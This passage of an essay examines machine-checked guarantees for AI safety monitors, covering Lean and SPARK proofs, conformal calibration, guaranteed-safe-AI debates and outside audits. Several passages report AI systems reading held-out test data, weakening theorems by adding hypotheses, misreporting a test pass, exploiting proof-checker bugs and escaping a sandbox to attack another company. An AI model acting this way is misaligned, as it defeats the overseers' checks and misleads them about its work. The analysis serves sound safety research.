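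The Lean theorem also requires exactly uniform p-values, which Sargsyan's own test can't produce. The test compares two models on the same examples and randomly flips the signs of the differences. With ten examples there are 1,024 ways to do this, so the p-value can't be below 1/1,024. The chance of a p-value of 0.0005 or less is then 0 instead of the 0.0005 that uniformity requires. This makes the test conservative, and on paper the theorem also holds for such p-values, but Sargsyan has not yet extended the Lean proof to them.

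### Real numbers and floating point

The Lean proof uses real numbers, but a program rounds them, so Sargsyan also wrote the threshold calculation in SPARK, a form of the programming language Ada whose tools can prove properties of code. Sargsyan wanted to prove that no threshold exceeds the remaining budget, but this is false without further conditions. In one example with two tests, rounding pushes the threshold about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ above the budget. This excess would make no practical difference to a 5% target, but it prevents the proof.

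Sargsyan fixed the problem in two ways. One version of the code lowers any threshold that exceeds the budget. The other uses LORD's formula unchanged but requires a safety margin. For up to 10,000 tests, the weights must leave at least 0.000364 of the starting budget W₀ unallocated. The paper's settings leave at least 8.5 times that amount. The SPARK tools proved all 716 checks that needed a prover, 532 of them for the version with the margin.

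Lean and SPARK have checked the same formula in different arithmetic, but no computer has checked the step that connects the two results. In exact arithmetic, this step is easy. After R discoveries, the remaining budget is W₀ + (α − W₀)R minus the sum of the thresholds. If the budget is never negative, that sum is at most W₀ + (α − W₀)R. This is at most α when R is 0 and at most αR otherwise, which is the inequality that the Lean proof uses. In floating-point arithmetic, the stored budget differs slightly from the exact one. Someone would have to trace the effect of that difference on the final rate and have a computer check the result. SampCert, the verified noise generator for differential privacy, avoids this problem by using only whole numbers.

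Sargsyan lists other gaps in the verification. An unverified program computes the weights, and nothing checks the margin while the system runs. The experiments used a separate Haskell program, which matched the SPARK code bit for bit over 200,000 steps.

Both proofs assume, without proving, that the p-values are valid. In a simulation with no real effects, a common t-test on overlapping splits of the same data gave p-values below 0.05 in 37% of cases, while the sign-flipping test did so in 4.9%. Even a perfectly managed budget can't correct for the t-test's invalid p-values. Access to the test data matters too. When told to maximize accuracy with any data it could find, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that read the held-out data every time. The code always failed in a sandbox that didn't contain the held-out file, but Sargsyan's main system doesn't use the sandbox yet.

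### Assumptions with a name

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, prove a guarantee for several thresholds that a user sets one after another. They apply it to inventory planning, but the theorem could also cover a system that blocks a transcript only if a fast monitor flags it and a slower one confirms the flag. If each monitor catches 90% of the harmful transcripts that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

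The method uses fresh transcripts for each threshold. For the slower monitor, the company keeps only the fresh transcripts that the fast one flags. The proof requires these transcripts and a new flagged one to be exchangeable. Yang and colleagues prove exchangeability on paper, but their Lean code assumes it as a named hypothesis. Lean checks what follows from it, including the multiplication of 0.9 by 0.9. In an appendix, they list the status of each result and write, "The paper is not fully formally verified."

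The hypothesis can fail if the thresholds share data. Suppose there are 40 calibration cases. The first threshold keeps the low scores and the second keeps the high scores among those, each with a target of one half. The thresholds are the 21st-lowest and 11th-lowest of the 40 scores. A new score is equally likely to fall into any of the 41 gaps around the old ones, and 10 of these gaps lie between the thresholds, so the new case passes both with probability 10/41, or 24.4%, below the target of 25%. The loss can be larger if someone also retrains the second model on the earlier calibration cases. With 50 reused cases and 49 fresh ones, a stage with a target of 90% may achieve only 80%.

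The Lean theorem remains true in these examples, but it doesn't apply to them, and Lean can't warn the user. Because the hypothesis is named, a reader can see which assumption to check. An auditor could skip the multiplication and ask whether the company used fresh transcripts for each threshold. But naming the assumption adds no evidence for it, since anyone can write the same line in a Lean file when the assumption is false. Someone could prove this hypothesis in Lean, because it follows from independent sampling and fresh data, but no proof could establish that next year's attacks will resemble the calibration cases.

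AI systems can also add a hypothesis to avoid a step they can't prove. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, call this "hypothesis laundering". The resulting file compiles and has no step marked as unproved, but the theorem is weaker than the original. In their system, one AI agent compares every hypothesis of a main theorem with the textbook and checks whether the hypotheses can all be true at once. By default, the system removes any hypothesis that has no basis in the text and no technical reason in Lean.

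Some added requirements are legitimate. If a function has no finite integral, Lean sets its integral to 0, so a condition that an error integral must shrink towards zero could be met even when the integral isn't finite. Wei and colleagues therefore explicitly require the integral to be finite, which the textbook takes for granted. The auditing agent is a language model and could misread the textbook, but people also audited the proofs.

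Their library covers the theory of very large samples, with five main theorems as entry points. These theorems describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, so they don't give a company an exact bound for 300 transcripts.

### What it takes to formalize a paper

Some machine learning papers now come with a Lean appendix. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) determines how quickly the best possible learner can improve when there are many labels to choose from. A footnote to the abstract describes the main theorems as machine-checked. According to the appendix, Lean checked the proof that no learner can do better than a certain rate, except for one imported result that it verified only in a special case. The Lean proof that a learner achieves the rate assumes several results from earlier papers and omits the last calculation. The code has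 about 4,500 lines, partly because Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacked some basic tools of learning theory.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, had AI models formalize two theorems about a simplified kind of neural network. The formalization exposed a gap in one proof, which failed when the function to be learned was zero everywhere, and they closed the gap. They did not formalize a corollary that relies on real algebraic geometry and geometric invariant theory.

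*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that looks for errors in a paper, asks the author about unclear statements and major repairs, and then writes the Lean proofs. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers:

| Subject | Results | Proved in Lean | Errors and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 7 | 5 were wrong as printed |
| Optimal transport | 12 | 12 | None needed |
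| Neural causal models | 29 | 20 | 15 needed revision, 2 had no repair |

One of the errors was in a formula for the effect of a treatment when conditions are extreme. The tool constructed a case in which the formula gives 3/2 but the true effect is 3/4. The treated people's outcomes grow with the size of a shock, but the untreated people's outcomes would have shown almost no such growth under treatment. The data show outcomes under treatment only for the treated people, so the formula gives twice the true average effect. The authors kept the formula and added conditions that exclude such cases. The error is substantive for anyone who had used the formula without those conditions. Even the seven proved results rely on an outside assumption, because one rate comes from a cited paper and enters the Lean code as a hypothesis.

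The time and money required are harder to establish. *PaperFormalizer* gives no figures for either, and Furman and colleagues did not keep complete records. Zhang and colleagues spent 500 hours on 30,000 lines, or 60 lines an hour. At that rate, the 4,500 lines by Li and colleagues would take 75 hours, and the 26,000 lines for the paper on extreme events would take about 430. These estimates are probably too high for current models, which need less supervision than Claude Opus 4.5, though an expert still has to check the statements.

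The work needed to formalize a theorem depends heavily on how much of the background is already in a library. A theorem that relies on a field the library lacks, such as geometric invariant theory, can require far more work than its own proof suggests. Long chains of cited results also take a lot of work, so *PaperFormalizer* usually leaves them as assumptions. Procedures that adapt to their own results remain difficult too, as the open part of the LORD proof shows.

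The basic guarantees for monitors should take much less work to verify. The exact bound for 300 transcripts requires only a binomial probability, and conformal calibration requires an argument about ranks. Yang and colleagues have already checked several lemmas about ranked scores in Lean. For the 300 transcripts, a verified program could avoid floating-point arithmetic by using exact fractions to confirm that 0.99^300 is below 0.05. That is enough to establish a bound of 1%, without calculating 1 − 0.05^(1/300).

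## Requiring a checked guarantee before deployment

A computer can check the proof behind a monitor's guarantee, but anyone deciding whether to deploy the monitor needs to know more than that. Suppose a company's monitor flags every transcript that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of 999 harmful calibration transcripts, and the company claims that this method misses at most 1% of harmful transcripts on average. Seven links connect the theorem to the monitor in use:

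| Link | What the decision maker needs | Status | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A proof that a new harmful transcript has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, if it is exchangeable with the 999 old ones | Provable | Anyone who runs Lean on the proof |
| Formal statement | A Lean theorem that means the same as the company's claim | Testable, by trying special cases | A statistician who reads Lean |
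| Threshold code | A program that picks the tenth-lowest score and flags ties | Provable | Specialists in software verification |
| Arithmetic | Rounding that doesn't undermine the guarantee | Provable for the threshold, testable for the scores | Engineers with access to the deployed system |
| Calibration data | Fresh, correctly labelled transcripts, with no harmful ones left out | Testable in part | An assessor who can see the transcripts and how staff collected them |
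| Match to deployment | Future harmful transcripts that resemble the 999 | Only assumable | Nobody in advance, though testers can prove it wrong |
| Changes after release | The same monitor, threshold and kind of use | Provable for the files, only assumable for users and attackers | An assessor with continuing access |

Someone needs to read the formal statement carefully, because a true theorem can be weaker than what the company announces. For example, the Lean theorem might cover the average over calibration sets, while the company announces 95% confidence in this particular threshold, which would require the fifth-lowest score. The reader should also check for added assumptions. The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* warns that an AI may add an axiom to make a proof easier, and shows that the proof assistant ACL2 accepts a "proof" that 1 + 1 = 3 if the user marks part of the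 code as trusted.

An off-by-one index in the threshold code breaks the guarantee, because using the eleventh-lowest score allows a miss rate of 1.1%. A proof can rule out this error, but only in the program it describes. The LessWrong post describes giving an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asking for a test. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. A company would therefore have to show that it runs the verified program.

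The program can check the threshold's rank without decimals by confirming that 10 × 100 is at most 1,000. The scores are harder to verify because they come from a neural network. As with randomized smoothing, however, the theorem covers the network's rounding if the company computes the 999 scores on the system it deploys.

Labelling mistakes matter most when they leave harmful transcripts out. Suppose staff mistook ten harmful transcripts for harmless ones, and all ten would have scored below the threshold. The tenth-lowest of the 999 scores is then the twentieth-lowest of 1,009, and the miss rate is 20/1,010, or about 2%. If the ten are among 100,000 transcripts labelled harmless, relabelling a random 1,000 of those has about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten.

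### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose requiring developers of the most dangerous systems to supply a guarantee that covers each system's effects on the world. The guarantee would have three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a machine that makes DNA, the specification could forbid sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier would have to approve each sequence before the machine made it.

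The conformal monitor has a very simple world model, which is that new harmful transcripts are exchangeable with the old ones. Dalrymple and colleagues consider such assumptions too strong for dangerous systems, partly because a system might recognize a test and behave differently in use. They also point out that testers can miss what users find quickly. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

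Their strongest argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model puts these beliefs in writing, so a regulator can dispute them. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure that it does. But the bound for the 300 transcripts assumed only that the transcripts were independent and had the same chance of a miss. It didn't require a model of how the monitor works or what attackers want. A statistical test can therefore support a narrow claim even when nobody can build a full world model.

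A world model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A company could likewise recalibrate its monitor every few months, but a 1% target would require at least 99 new harmful transcripts each time.

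### The dispute over modelling the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the proof is the easy part. Engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have caused a crash. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the human body over years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

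Dickson also writes that supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. That answers the point about 0%, but guaranteeing even a 1% limit requires a trustworthy model.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, there is no need to simulate the human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann would add a program that watches for data the model didn't predict and switches to a more cautious system when it finds any.

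A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and useful. The monitor example shows how hard it is to be both. The most cautious model of an attacker allows any transcript, and the only monitor that is safe under it flags everything. The earlier assumption that no kind of harmful transcript becomes more than five times as common gives a usable limit of 5%, but nobody can prove that attackers will stay within that fivefold increase.

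The two sides' views on language models are closer than they first appear. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Ammann recommends it instead for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds favors using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Both positions are compatible with proving properties of the monitor's code.

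Dickson's last objection applies even to that code, since a customer using a system over the internet can't tell whether a proof describes that system. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could show that the company hasn't replaced its monitor, but not that the monitor still suits the transcripts it receives.

### Four conditions on a proof of safety

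In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Kang and Kim examine what a proof of safety can establish. A Σ₁ claim is that something exists, such as a proof or a successful attack, and one example proves it. A Π₁ claim is that something holds in every case, for instance that no input lets a program escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment. Passing tests can't prove a Π₁ claim unless they cover every case.

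Kang and Kim's main example is an escape in July 2026. OpenAI had tested the sandbox where its AI agents worked on hacking tasks, but the agents got out through a software package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A finite proof can cover every case by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after each step of the program and rules out a violation. For a program that releases an AI model's answers, the invariant could be that the monitor has scored every released answer. This is true at the start, when the program has released nothing. If each step releases an answer only after the monitor has scored it, the invariant stays true and the program can't release an unscored answer.

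According to Kang and Kim, such a proof makes the deployed system safe only under four conditions:

- The verifier is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs. Version 4.34.0 of Lean fixed three bugs that violated this condition, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two proofs of a contradiction.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent. If a theory proved a program safe and some input still caused a violation after s steps, the theory could also prove the violation, because running a program for s steps is a finite calculation. It would then contradict itself.
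- The formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it.
- The mathematical model of the program matches the deployed system.

The tests of OpenAI's sandbox assumed that agents could use the registry only to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

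Kang and Kim also prove that better AI attackers can't remove the basic limit on testing. Any automatic rule for deciding when to stop searching for attacks will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. The result doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe, so a company can still design its software with that goal.

The monitor's 1% miss rate is a different kind of claim because it is a probability that depends on which transcripts people will send. Kang and Kim hold that no verifier can determine such a probability from mathematics alone. A proof could show that every answer passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones.

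### A predictor with an unproved condition

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend a guarantee to an AI model's own behavior. The proposed model only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer whose release would, by the model's estimates, raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm.

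Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its released answers together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a fixed limit. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

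The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, so the theorem doesn't yet provide a numerical bound for any real system.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 critical turns in each conversation. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). The researchers stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If the errors aren't independent, R could be far larger, because a single flaw could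 cause all of them. If one predictor in 1,000 underrates every kind of slow psychological harm, the dangerous share could be close to one in 1,000.

The safety argument also requires all the released answers together to stay within the limit on log-odds, even if the predictor makes the best possible use of its data. The guardrail doesn't ensure this, because it checks each answer separately. Suppose the harm starts with a probability of one in a million and each answer raises its log-odds by 0.01, too little for the guardrail to withhold the answer. If these increases add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the probability of harm to about 2%.

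Bengio and colleagues write that this condition "must be checked or assumed" for each harm and each deployment. More accurate training can't replace the condition, because if the ideal predictor exceeds the limit, training brings the real predictor closer to a dangerous target. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among a limited number of answers. If the limit is 1 and there are 1,000 answers, each answer could add at most 0.001. The developer would still have to show that the increases add up in this way.

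### What outside assessors check now

Developers currently support their safety claims mostly with tests and written arguments. The safety levels Anthropic introduced in 2023, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarize them, classify models by the harm they could help cause, and the definitions contain no failure rates. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, and thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits the August 2026 edition with revealing much that the company did not have to disclose.

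METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of these reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models pose very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it also judged whether the company's redactions were justified.

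Reviews like these can expose a weak argument, but they don't produce an error rate, and neither do attacks on a monitor. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is useful evidence about how well a guarantee matches deployment, because it shows where a monitor fails against a determined person. But to estimate how often the monitor would miss an attack, the tester would also have to know how often real attackers would try each method.

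METR's reviewers already read material that the public can't see. If a company also showed an assessor its calibration data, the assessor could relabel a sample of the transcripts and find out how many attack templates they came from. The company could publish those results along with the Lean proof, the number of transcripts and the threshold's rank, without releasing the transcripts. Ammann also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could use one to show that its threshold is the tenth-lowest of 999 secret scores, but this wouldn't show that the scores belong to harmful transcripts.

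No developer or regulator appears to require a machine-checked guarantee for a monitor yet. Few companies could supply one, since Schirmer and colleagues knew of no language model monitor with a guaranteed miss rate before their own in 2026. Levy and Perl's statistical certificates are still a proposal.

Requiring checks of only the theorem and the code might not reduce the risk much. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the theorem or code and a 10% chance of one in the data or the match to deployment, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one flaw is then 10.9%, and a perfect proof of the theorem and code lowers it to 10%. If an assessor's check of the data halved the 10% chance, the total would fall to 5.95% without the proof.
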